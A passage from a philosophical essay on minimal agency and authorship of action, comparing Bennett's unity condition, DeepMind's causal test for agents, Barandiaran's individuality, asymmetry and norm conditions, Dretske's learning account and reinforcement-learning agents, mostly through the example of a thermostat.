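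Bennett noticed this problem after readers objected to an example in an earlier book. He had described a lake whose behaviour tended to preserve the local wildlife, and had said that only the unity condition stopped it from having that goal. He now thinks that a goal must also explain something, which it does only if it could have supported a prediction. His analogy is a man called Joe who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, which happen to be exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. We can describe all his hatreds in one sentence, but this gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits.

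The common cause has to explain why the animal has many mechanisms that get food, and not merely why it has the particular ones it does. A single enormous mutation might by chance give an animal dozens of ways of getting food that its parents lacked. These mechanisms would have a common cause, but seeing some of them would give us no reason to expect the others.

Evolution can provide such an explanation, because animals inherited these mechanisms from ancestors that survived by using them to get food. A designer can also provide one, if she included the mechanisms so that the system would pursue the goal. For example, if an architect chose the spring and the blinds to keep the house warm, we can predict that she also insulated the roof. Learning can provide one too, because an animal that learns from experience will probably find new ways to get what it wants, even if it acquired the goal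 by a freak mutation.

The architect's house still seems a poor candidate for having beliefs. Bennett can accept this because he offers necessary conditions, not sufficient ones. He suggests that the routes from input to output may have to share some physical parts, and that a thinking system may have to store information that affects its later behaviour, but he doesn't develop either idea. Without some such requirement, a house full of unconnected gadgets would come much too close to meeting the conditions for having a mind.

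In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) doubts that the unity condition can separate real goals from apparent ones, because one theorist's unifying concept may be another's inflated shorthand for a list of automatic responses. He thinks that all systems, including humans, only approximate what is appropriate to their situation, some better than others, and that even engineers may be "doltish and habit-bound". He agrees with Bennett, however, that evolution or learning can give us reason to expect further appropriate responses, and does not see how their views on this differ.

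The two positions are closer than their language suggests. Bennett has a good answer to the complaint that a goal-based explanation is only shorthand for a list of responses, because the list doesn't predict the next response. His answer holds whenever evolution, design or learning supports the goal-based prediction. But he treats the unity condition as a matter of degree, so he can't use it to draw a sharp line between real and approximate goals.

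### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, proposes a different test. It defines an agent as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different consequences. A policy is a rule that selects a system's actions based on the information it has. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

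In their worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, it has a 70% chance of finding the cheese, either by not slipping when the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9) or by slipping when the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1). If it goes left, its chance is 30%.

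If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, left becomes the better choice, with a 70% chance of getting the cheese. The same happens if she instead changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. If she makes both changes, right is best again. A mouse that changes its policy to match is an agent by this definition.

The mouse must have a chance to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting it back in the middle square repeatedly so that it can learn from earlier rounds. If the experimenter changes the ice in only one round, after the mouse has settled on a policy, the mouse can't adapt, and its failure to adapt isn't evidence against its being an agent.

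To identify the mouse's goal, the experimenter can run a further experiment in which the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. She should also check that the mouse stops adapting when its choice has no effects at all. If its behaviour still changed with the ice, something other than the consequences of its choice would be responsible.

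To test the thermostat, Kenton and colleagues suppose that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. On the mild evening described earlier, the room loses 3 degrees an hour. When it reaches 66, the switch closes as usual, but the altered heater cools the room by another 15 degrees an hour. Twenty minutes later the room is at 60 and the switch is still closed. The thermostat never reverses its rule, so it is not an agent.

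The thermostat runs the heater for longer when someone opens a window, but this does not count as adapting, because the test is about the thermostat's rule and only its output changes. The switch still closes at 66 and opens at 70.

If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a different thermostat, presumably one that opened the switch when the room was cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent under the definition. The thermostat alone is not, because its rule became fixed when someone built it, and only the designers could respond to a change in the heater. Kenton and colleagues say something similar about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer changes.

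Including a thermostat's creation process in the test is reasonable for detecting goal-directed behaviour, since simple systems often get much of their direction from whatever made them. But it tells us little about whether the thermostat is the author of its actions. If a plumber picks a rock to block a pipe, the plumber and the rock together also pass the test, because she would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, yet the plumber does all the adapting. If we test only what the thermostat does by itself, it fails for the same reason as the rock.

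Kenton and colleagues describe several limits of their test. Their proof that the procedure finds the right agents relies on certain assumptions, including that every agent always makes the best choice for its goals, which people don't. If a person and a robot share the same goal, the procedure wrongly counts them as one agent. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. One could even describe the mouse as following a single fixed rule for learning from experience, in which case its rule would never change.

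The causal test and the unity condition can give different results. Bennett imagines animals that have a huge variety of inborn ways to get food but cannot learn. They satisfy his unity condition because evolution explains why they have so many methods. But they would behave the same way if one of those methods stopped working, so they fail the causal test unless we count evolution as part of the system.

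A slightly improved thermostat shows the opposite. Suppose it has an extra part that reverses the switch if the room keeps getting colder for an hour after the switch closes. It would adapt to the altered heater, so it passes the causal test, at least for that change. But it still has one kind of input and one kind of output, and one slightly longer mechanistic rule covers everything it does. The woman who turns on a light passes both tests. She could use a lamp or a candle instead, and if an electrician rewired the switch to do something else, she would soon stop using it for the light.

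## Boundary, activity and norms as conditions of minimal agency

A bacterium that swims towards sugar presumably has no intentions, and its behaviour may be too uniform to satisfy Bennett's unity condition. Even so, swimming towards sugar looks like something the bacterium does, whereas drifting in a current does not.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, try to explain such cases without mentioning beliefs or desires. They object that definitions of agency in robotics and AI usually rely on undefined terms. For example, a well-known textbook defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which doesn't explain what acting is. But they find that these definitions share the idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to a goal or norm, in some environment.

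They derive three conditions from this core. Individuality requires the system to be distinct from its surroundings, interactional asymmetry requires it to be the source of its activity, and normativity requires it to regulate that activity by its own norms. They hold that each condition is necessary for minimal agency and that the three together are sufficient. Minimal agency is the simplest kind of agency and doesn't require mental representations. It corresponds to the weak reading of authorship.

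### Individuality

We can group objects into a system however we like. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to think of them together. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's boundary can't depend on an observer in this way. The observer is presumably an agent too, so its own boundary would depend on another observer, leading to an infinite regress. They conclude that an agent must define its own identity and so distinguish itself from its surroundings.

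A system needs more than parts that hold together to have an identity of its own. Gravity holds a planetary system together without giving it one, and what counts as part of a clock depends on someone who uses it to tell the time. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that an organism has its own identity, whereas an artefact has only the one people grant it. A bacterium, for example, keeps producing the molecules it consists of, including those that form the membrane between it and the surrounding water.

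The regress argument doesn't quite establish this conclusion. The regress stops if some things have boundaries that don't depend on an observer, and a pebble has such a boundary but doesn't produce it. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) excludes rocks for other reasons: they can do no work and generate no changing internal states when left alone. Those are good reasons to deny that a pebble acts, but they concern its activity, not whether it is an individual. If agents must produce themselves, the reason probably has more to do with norms.

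### The gliding bird and the diver

An organism and its environment constantly affect each other, so we need a way to tell which of them is the source of an interaction. One proposal is that the source is whichever one supplies the energy. A cell spends its own energy when it pumps ions out through its membrane, but not when water seeps in and bursts it. Barandiaran and colleagues reject this proposal because gliding to a perch is something a bird does, even though most of the energy comes from the wind. The bird controls its flight with slight movements of its wings.

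Another proposal is to measure statistically whether changes in the system regularly precede and predict changes in the environment. But suppose one person dives off a cliff into the sea and another falls off it. Gravity and air resistance govern both descents, which differ physically only for a split second at the edge. Statistics could detect that difference only in a large sample of nearly identical falls, although plainly only the diver acted.

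Barandiaran and colleagues therefore replace causation with a weaker idea, modulation, which they express in three equations. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

- dS/dt = F(S, E)
- dE/dt = G(S, E)
- Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment. Each changes at a rate that depends on both states and on background conditions, such as whether the diver is standing on something. The equations for S and E are symmetric, since we could swap the labels. The equation for p adds an asymmetry, because it describes the agent changing one of the background conditions, p, during a limited period, and the environment has no matching equation. The diver uses her leg muscles to go from standing on rock to free fall. Gravity then pulls her down, but she made the change from standing to falling. In the middle of a field, the same muscle movements would only have produced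 a hop.

An agent must modulate its interactions systematically and repeatedly, though not all the time. The environment can also change the background conditions, for example if a cliff edge crumbles, but Barandiaran and colleagues say that it typically doesn't. This seems doubtful, because winter systematically and repeatedly changes the conditions under which a bear finds food, and winter isn't an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that their account of asymmetry is incomplete and expect a better one to connect asymmetry with norms.

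### Norms and the possibility of failure

A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual, and her tremor comes from her own body, but the tremor is not an action. Barandiaran and colleagues think this is because no norm of hers applies to it. She can succeed or fail when she reaches for a glass, but a tremor can't succeed or fail. Similarly, a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature. The norm must also be the agent's own, not just a standard that an observer uses to judge the behaviour.

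They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Interaction | Is the system an individual? | Is it the source of the interaction? | Does the interaction answer to its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
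| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food by a mechanism that depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These verdicts apply to particular interactions. The person with the tremor is still an agent when she reaches for the glass, and the kitten is still an agent when it crawls to its mother.

Suppose the mother leaves and the kitten starts to shiver. The kitten is an individual, its own muscles produce the heat, and the shivering helps keep its temperature within the range it needs to survive. The shivering seems to meet all three conditions, but most people would say it is something that happens to a kitten, much as the regulation of water in the blood happens in a woman. If so, the conditions are not jointly sufficient, even if each is necessary. Barandiaran and colleagues raise a similar question about reflexes, which can benefit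 an organism even though they operate independently of the rest of it. They suggest the agent must be involved as a whole, but leave the details to future work.

They also define an agent more formally, as an autonomous system that adaptively modulates its interaction with its environment. A system is autonomous if it is a network of processes in which each depends on another and enables another, so that any of them would run down if isolated. A modulation is adaptive if it helps maintain some of these processes.

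Taken strictly, the definition requires an action to help maintain the system, so a bacterium that follows sugar into a trap would not be acting. But normativity requires that actions can fail. The shorter version of the definition avoids this problem by requiring only that the system be capable of adaptive regulation. The bacterium has that capacity, so its swimming into the trap can count as a failed action.

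### The thermostat

The thermostat isn't in the table, but it appears to fail the individuality condition. Its parts don't produce or repair one another, and the sensor would last just as long if it were removed. It also seems to be our choice whether the heater counts as part of the system.

The formal definition makes this less certain, because the whole heating cycle comes close to being an autonomous system. The switch closes and starts the heater, the heater warms the air, the warm air opens the switch, and the room cools until the switch closes again. Each process depends on another and enables another, and removing any of them stops the cycle.

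A defender of the definition could reply that a heating cycle loses nothing by stopping. The owner can turn the heating off in May and on again in October, whereas a bacterium that starves for long enough loses the parts it would need to start again. This reply seems right, but it relies on the idea that an organism's activity produces its parts. The general definition doesn't require this, because Barandiaran and colleagues wanted it to cover habits and social customs as well as cells.

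The thermostat does better on asymmetry, but only under one of two descriptions. On the mild evening described earlier, the room loses 3 degrees an hour and the heater adds 15 when it is on. The room's temperature changes by 15h − 3 degrees an hour, where h is 1 if the heater is on and 0 if it is off. If we treat h as a background condition, the thermostat repeatedly changes that condition and so modulates its interaction with the room. If we treat h as part of the thermostat's own state, the equations for S and E already cover everything, and the equation for p isn't needed. Both descriptions predict the same temperatures. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that what counts as a parameter is often the modeller's choice, although they think some conditions, such as the diver's position at the cliff edge, can't be redescribed as ordinary variables.

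The thermostat most clearly fails the normativity condition. A room at 50 degrees is bad for the people in it but does not affect whether the thermostat continues to exist. Its set point is a derived goal, and Barandiaran and colleagues say a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside should not serve as a model of agency.

### How self-maintenance could produce a norm

Barandiaran describes a protocell, a simplified precursor of a living cell, that illustrates where an organism's norms might come from. Substance A turns into B and some waste. B turns into C and also produces the molecules of a membrane. C combines with food from outside to make two units of A, and the process repeats. The membrane holds everything together, but its molecules decay, so B must produce new ones fast enough to replace them. The membrane must also let food in slowly enough that the cell doesn't burst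 and fast enough that the reactions don't run down. The cell disintegrates if any of these rates is wrong, and in that sense there is a right rate for each process, even though nobody chose it.

Barandiaran and Egbert (2014), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, tested this idea on an even simpler computer model. In most earlier models, the modeller chose the limits, such as a minimum level of food or water, and studied how an animal could stay within them. Barandiaran and Egbert wanted the limits to come from the metabolism itself.

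Their model cell contains a quantity A of chemicals that turn food, F, into more of themselves. With the constants they chose, A changes at the rate 0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A. The first term is production from food, the second is the reverse reaction, and the third is decay.

Suppose F stays at 1.4. If A starts at 2, production is 2.8 and losses are 2.6, so A grows until it settles at about 7.57. If A starts at 1.5, production is about 1.58 and losses are about 1.75, so A shrinks to nothing. The dividing line between these outcomes is a starting A of about 1.76. If F is below about 1.1, the cell dies however much A it starts with.

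A cell with 1.5 units of A where F is 1.4 is in what Barandiaran and Egbert call the precarious region. It is still alive, but it will die unless its surroundings change. If it quickly reaches a place where F is 1.6, production rises to 1.8 and it recovers. If A falls too low, the cell enters a terminal region, where the food supply can't increase fast enough to save it. For each point in the precarious region, Barandiaran and Egbert calculate the smallest steady increase in food that would save the cell in time. These values form a "normative field", in which failure has degrees and can sometimes be reversed.

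They then let the cell swim in a space with more food in the middle, and count its behaviour as norm-following if its effect on the food supply correlates positively with the field. In one version the cell alternates between swimming straight and turning at random, like the bacterium *E. coli*. In the other it always heads directly towards more food. But this cell would swim the same way whether thriving or starving, so its behaviour matches the norm without being sensitive to it. This may be why the bacterium in the 2009 table swims by a mechanism that depends on its metabolism.

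In the model, a limit follows from the system's own dynamics, but this doesn't settle whether the limit is a norm. The equation has two stable states, one with plenty of A and one with none, and nothing in the mathematics makes one of them better. Barandiaran and Egbert know David Hume's point that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". Following Kant, they reply that an organism's norms come from the conditions that make its existence possible, rather than from what it happens to do. A system for which anything could go well or badly exists only in the living state.

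This reply explains why only some systems have norms, but it doesn't show that the norms must favour survival. A hunger striker refuses food because of a political commitment, and her refusal is clearly an action. Barandiaran and colleagues can partly accommodate her, because they allow for norms that come from psychological and social forms of life. But if she dies, her commitment can no longer maintain itself. For people, then, self-maintenance is at best one source of norms among several.

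### Whether an artefact could qualify

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says minimal agency involves metabolic self-maintenance, and concludes that artificial systems are incapable of even this kind of agency. But Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency, not necessary. An agent's self-sustaining network could consist of habits, for example, since a habit persists through repetition and fades without it. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) also says the self-sustaining process need not be metabolic, and gives the example of a philosopher who struggles to write well partly because being a philosopher is part of his identity.

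The encyclopedia supports its conclusion with a remark by Barandiaran and colleagues about how much is still needed to develop artificial forms of agency. But in the same sentence they say that their definition indicates the goals to achieve along the way, which suggests that they thought artificial agency was possible. The encyclopedia therefore seems to be wrong about the definition, although its conclusion may be right about most existing machines.

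Barandiaran says that robots depend on people for their design and continued existence. A kitten depends on its mother, though, so dependence alone can't disqualify robots as agents. A more plausible reason to exclude them is that a kitten uses its food to build and repair itself, while somebody else has to repair a robot. If chemists made a protocell that fed and maintained itself, it would satisfy the definition even though it was an artefact.

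*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) discusses an attempt to give a program individuality through a cryptographic key, a secret code it uses to sign transactions on a public blockchain. Every transaction requires a fee, so the program can continue only while it can pay. The proposal describes the key as providing "identity by declaration" and leaves open whether the need to pay could become one of the program's own norms.

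The key is a poor substitute for a membrane. Anyone who copied it could sign as the same individual, and the key would still exist if the program stopped. The fee is more promising because running out of money has real consequences for the program. But if somebody paid the fee later, the program could presumably start again with nothing lost.

A committee may be a better candidate. Barandiaran lists human organisations among self-maintaining systems and counts governments as agents. A committee that recruits replacements for its retiring members can outlast any of its members, much as a cell outlasts its molecules. A committee that exists only because a university appoints its members every year is less clearly self-maintaining.

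### Does agency depend on a frame of reference?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent depends on how we look at it. They start from the 2009 conditions but separate having a goal from adapting one's behaviour to pursue it, which gives them four properties: a boundary, being the source of one's actions, a goal and adaptivity. They argue that deciding whether a system has each property requires a prior choice, which they call arbitrary. Together the four choices make up a reference frame.

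Their argument about boundaries uses Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of her or as part of her surroundings. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network, we could count the whole network as the agent or only its last few layers. The choice can change, for example, which policy is best for the agent.

Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that a self-producing system determines its own boundary. The person's heart and lungs depend on each other and would decay without the rest of her body, but the stick would remain a stick without her, so it is outside the system, however useful it is to her. The neural network doesn't produce itself, whichever layers we include, so on their view it contains no individual whose boundary we could misidentify.

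The spider is a harder case because it and its web depend on each other. The spider repairs the web, which would otherwise fall apart, and might starve without the prey the web catches. Barandiaran and colleagues' criterion therefore seems to make the web part of the system. They ask whether such features of the environment should count as part of the agent, but they don't answer. So there may be more than one reasonable boundary for a spider. Most boundaries are still wrong, however. For example, a boundary that included a nearby stone would be wrong because the spider and the stone don't maintain each other, however we choose to frame the system.

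On the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' admission that their causal test depends on which variables a model includes. By itself this isn't very worrying, since a mouse adapts to the ice even if a model that leaves out the ice can't show it. The thermostat's heater supports Abel and colleagues better. We can treat h as a background condition or as part of the thermostat's state, and neither description leaves anything out. The verdict on asymmetry here depends on which we choose, and the 2009 paper offers no principle for choosing.

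Abel and colleagues also argue that we can attribute some goal to any system. For example, we can say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has that temperature as its goal, and that a rock on a slope has the goal of rolling down. They cite a result about inferring goals from behaviour: a goal that assigns zero value to every outcome fits any behaviour, because it makes every choice equally good. To exclude such goals we need an additional principle, such as a preference for simpler explanations or the usefulness that Dennett looks for in the intentional stance.

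This is a serious problem for anyone who infers goals from behaviour alone. Barandiaran and colleagues instead look for norms in what a system needs to keep itself going. In the model cell, the dividing line is 1.76 units of A when F is 1.4, whatever anybody thinks the cell is trying to do. The rock has no such limit, since it is the same rock at the top of the hill and at the bottom. We do have to decide that self-maintenance is what matters, and the hunger striker is a reason to question that decision. But the decision isn't arbitrary, because this is a disagreement about a theory, which we can settle by argument.

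Whether a system is adaptive depends on what kind of change we require. A thermostat adapts if a change in its output is enough, but not if its rule has to change. Both statements are true because "adapts" has a different meaning in each, and specifying the kind of change settles whether the thermostat adapts.

Abel and colleagues give good evidence that judging agency requires prior choices, but much weaker evidence that these choices are arbitrary. They acknowledge that they have no precise definition of a reference frame and that it is unclear which principles for choosing one are defensible. In physics, an object's speed depends on the reference frame, but exact rules convert measurements between frames. Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency.

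Their view also makes it harder to say that somebody is mistaken about agency. People who watch shapes moving on a screen often see one shape as trying to catch another. Barandiaran considers this an error, because genuine agents produce and sustain themselves. But if every frame were equally good, the viewers would just be using a different frame from Barandiaran's.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) reports that McGregor had earlier found the 2009 definition difficult to formalise and preferred to interpret systems from outside with the intentional stance. Barandiaran and colleagues set a demanding standard. Ideally, someone could apply the definition almost automatically to a simulation with unlabelled variables to find the system, its norms and whether it is an agent. The model cell partly meets this standard, because even without labels we could see that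 A contributes to its own production and that F, when held fixed, does not. But the modellers still chose to represent a whole metabolism by a single quantity.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency were frame-dependent, it would be a property of a perspective and not of the system. This consequence is unwelcome but doesn't refute the view. They propose a necessary condition that is supposed to be measurable, based on three classes of systems. In the lowest class, the output depends only on the present input. In the middle class, it also depends on past inputs, but by a fixed rule. In the highest class, the system's own activity changes the rule, and they hold that agency requires this.

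They put the thermostat in the lowest class, but they also list "bang-bang" (on/off) thermostats in the middle one. A thermostat with two thresholds fits the middle class better, because between the thresholds its output depends on earlier temperatures. The thermostat's class may therefore depend on how much detail we include when describing it. Under either description its rule never changes, so it fails their condition for agency.

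## Goals given by a designer and goals of one's own

Most people who deny that a thermostat is an author give a simpler reason than its lack of a metabolism. The thermostat only does what somebody built and set it to do, so its actions are really that person's. As an argument, this runs:

1. The thermostat has the goal of keeping the room near 68 degrees only because its maker or user gave it that goal.
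2. If a system has a goal only because somebody gave it that goal, the goal belongs to that person and not to the system.
3. If a system acts for a goal that belongs to somebody else, what it does is that person's action and not its own.
4. So when the thermostat turns on the heater, this is the action of its maker or user.

The third premise is false as stated. An estate agent who sells a house pursues the owner's goal, but she is the one who shows buyers round and negotiates the price. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) describes this sense of "agent", in which the agent acts for a purpose that matters to somebody else. Likewise, a committee that rejects an application may be doing a job that a university gave it.

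A defender of the argument can reply that the estate agent took on the owner's goal because she has a goal of her own, such as earning a commission. The thermostat has only a derived goal, one it has because a maker or user gave it, and no intrinsic goal, which it would have for some other reason. This is a better argument, but it depends heavily on the second premise, and so on what makes a goal a system's own.

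### Why the switch controls the heater

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought the answer lay in how a system came to have its internal connections. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with a household thermostat. A drop in temperature is the triggering cause, because it sets off the process that turns on the heater. The structuring cause is the work of whoever wired the thermostat to the heater, which explains why a cold room makes the thermostat turn on the heater and not the washing machine. Dretske's own example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

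Dretske used the distinction to argue that reasons can explain actions in a physical world. A signal in a woman's nerves may fully explain why her arm went up. But when we ask why she raised it, he thinks we want to know why an internal state of that kind produces that movement in her, and her reasons can explain this even if physiology explains the movement completely.

According to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, Dretske found rough counterparts of belief and desire in a thermostat's temperature reading and its setting. But neither explains why the thermostat is wired to the furnace. An electrician connected them because she knew that the thermostat's indicator responds to temperature and she, or her customer, wanted a warm room, so the reasons for the connection were theirs and not the thermostat's.

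### Learning and the system's own reasons

Dretske's proposal is that a system has its own reasons for what it does only if learning established the connection, and did so because of what the internal state indicates. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets this out as three conditions that an output must meet to be an action:

- The system has a type of internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment.
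- The system learns to produce outputs of this type when it is in that state.
- It learns to do so partly because the state correlates with that feature.

Suppose a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system has a state that correlates with red pellets, and this state becomes connected to pecking because it indicates red pellets. If it had not indicated them, pecking would not have brought food. Dretske says the state now represents red pellets, and that the bird pecks because it thinks there is one in front of it.

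In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), Dretske contrasts a bird that eats red pellets with the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Botanists say it does this to attract pollinators. Dretske objects that the plant would change colour whether or not any pollinators came, whereas the bird would probably stop eating red pellets if they began to taste foul. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes Dretske's summary of what an agent needs: "The thinking must explain the doing."

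Requiring learning correctly excludes the thermostat, but it also excludes innate behaviour. Spiders can build webs without learning how, and a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it could have learned to. Dretske accepted this consequence and denied that there are innate beliefs. Dennett asked why only learning should count, since natural selection also preserves what has worked, over generations instead of within one life. One could answer that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents, but Butlin finds this unsatisfying. A better answer may be that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into making it, which learning provides. That is a reason to admire the flexibility of an animal that learns, but I don't think it is a reason to deny that building a web is the spider's own action.

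Ludwig raises a different difficulty. Suppose we became convinced that a man had existed for only five minutes. We would still say that he opened a window because he wanted fresh air, although he had no history of learning. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses a similar case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical duplicate of a human. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first, but this is hard to believe if Swampman walks to a tap, fills a glass and drinks.

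Ludwig also doubts that the account works for ordinary people. A man who believes that you have insulted him may hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else he believes and wants, so learning can't simply have connected the belief to one movement. Timing is also a problem, because on Dretske's account an internal state becomes a belief only by gaining control over some movement. The connection must exist before the belief does, so the belief can't explain it. These objections make it doubtful that learning is the only way for a system to acquire reasons of its own, though it may be one way.

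### Dennett on inherited goals

In "Evolution, Error and Intentionality" (1987), Dennett attacks the distinction between derived and intrinsic goals itself. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can survive until then only by hibernating in a capsule for some four hundred years. You build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger while you are unconscious. Since you can't foresee every problem, the robot has to make plans, learn from its mistakes and form alliances with other robots. It may adopt secondary goals that take a century to achieve, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission.

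Philosophers such as John Searle and Jerry Fodor hold that an artefact's states have only the meaning that people give them. On this view, a robot built to protect you doesn't really plan or decide anything. Daniel Dennett answers that we are in the same position. He borrows Richard Dawkins's picture of organisms as survival machines that natural selection designed to carry genes into the future. If the robot's goals are derived because it exists to protect you, then ours are derived because we exist to protect our genes. Dennett is mainly discussing what mental states are about, but his argument applies equally to goals.

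Dennett acknowledges that an engineer has purposes and foresight, while natural selection has neither. If a derived goal is one given by a maker or user, then our goals are not derived, and the distinction between derived goals and goals of one's own survives. But it is hard to see why a designer's foresight should matter so much. Suppose engineers carefully design one robot, and an exact duplicate emerges from blind trial and error. The two robots would look for fuel, bargain and make mistakes in the same way. Anyone who thinks that only the second robot's plans are its own has to explain why the engineers' foresight makes the first robot's plans any less its own.

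Dennett therefore has a strong case against the second premise, because a goal can come from elsewhere and still be one's own. It doesn't follow that the thermostat is in the same position as the robot. Dennett describes a vending machine that accepts American quarters. If someone ships it to Panama, it will also accept quarter-balboas, which for some years were made from the same metal stock. Once a Panamanian company chooses the machine to detect quarter-balboas, that becomes its job, and accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. The thermostat's goal likewise depends on how its owner uses it.

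The robot's goal depends much less on how anyone uses it. If a new owner wanted to use it as a garden shed, the robot would still go off to find fuel and move the capsule out of danger, and an observer could work out from this what it was trying to protect. Dennett denies that there is any deeper fact about what the robot, or a person, is really trying to achieve. Even if he is right, a goal that shows in many kinds of behaviour differs greatly from one that we know about only by asking the owner.

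### Rewards that engineers choose

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a goal but leaves the system to discover how to achieve it. Butlin argues that this method can produce agents, whereas supervised learning, in which a program learns from correct answers, does not.

Butlin's example of supervised learning is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it assigned a probability to each category, then adjusted its connections to bring its answer closer to the correct label. Some pattern of activity inside it came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the answer "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin explains that its answers don't affect which picture comes next, and its learning method would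 ignore such effects even if there were any.

In reinforcement learning, what the program does affects the situation it faces next. The program receives a number, the reward, instead of the correct answer, and it learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. It may have to give up a small reward now to reach a situation where it can get a larger one. An action that leads to such a situation has instrumental value, and Butlin holds that an agent must learn in a way that is sensitive to this value.

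A common method, Q-learning, shows how a program can do so. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. (It gives later rewards somewhat less weight.) After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, γ is the discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation.

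Suppose a heating program earns 10 points if the room is warm when the owner gets up at 7. At 5 it can leave the heater off, which earns 1 point for saving fuel but leaves too little time to warm the room. Or it can turn the heater on, which earns nothing yet, and collect the 10 points by keeping it on at 6. Let γ be 0.9, let all the estimates start at zero, and let the program correct each estimate by the whole error. (In practice programs usually correct by a fraction of it.)

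The first time the program turns the heater on at 5, the error is zero because it does not yet predict any later reward. An hour later it keeps the heater on, and its estimate for doing so rises to 10. The next time it turns the heater on at 5, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. This raises its estimate for starting early to 9, compared with 1 for leaving the heater off, so it begins to favor starting early.

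No engineer told this program to start heating at 5. It does so because of what early starts have led to. The same isn't true of a timer set to 5, or of a second program trained by supervised learning to copy the first one's choices. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because the consequences of heating early shaped only the examples it learned from, not the way it learned. He thinks the first program is still an agent if engineers stop it from learning, because those consequences did shape the way it learned. Under Kenton and colleagues' causal test, it usually would not be an agent at that point, because its policy no longer adapts.

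Some programs also learn a model of their environment and use it to predict the effects of their actions. A heating program of this kind would learn how fast the room warms and compare several schedules before choosing one. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that we may reasonably describe such programs as acting for reasons.

The engineers still decided that a warm room at 7 was worth 10 points. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) contrasts this with theories of animal motivation that trace rewards to the body's need to keep certain variables within limits, and those limits to evolution. But a rat did not choose to find food rewarding either. If an unchosen reward prevented the program from acting for reasons of its own, it would do the same to the rat. A better reason to treat them differently is that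 the rat will starve without food, while the program loses nothing it needs if the room is cold. This objection is about self-maintenance, and it would apply equally if the program's reward had come about by accident.

The engineers could change the reward tomorrow, and the program would then learn to keep the room cold. We can imagine somebody doing much the same to a person, so this possibility may not show that the program's goal isn't its own.

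### Designed and manipulated people

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, so she works out what would bring it about and creates a zygote that grows into a man, Ernie, who performs the required action at the right time. Fischer's *Zygote Argument Remixed* quotes Mele's description of Ernie as mentally healthy, highly self-controlled and a reliable deliberator.

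Mele's zygote argument has two premises. The first is that Ernie isn't free or responsible for what he does, because of how Diana made his zygote. The second is that there is no relevant difference between Ernie and someone conceived in the ordinary way in a deterministic universe. Together they imply that determinism rules out freedom and responsibility, which compatibilists deny.

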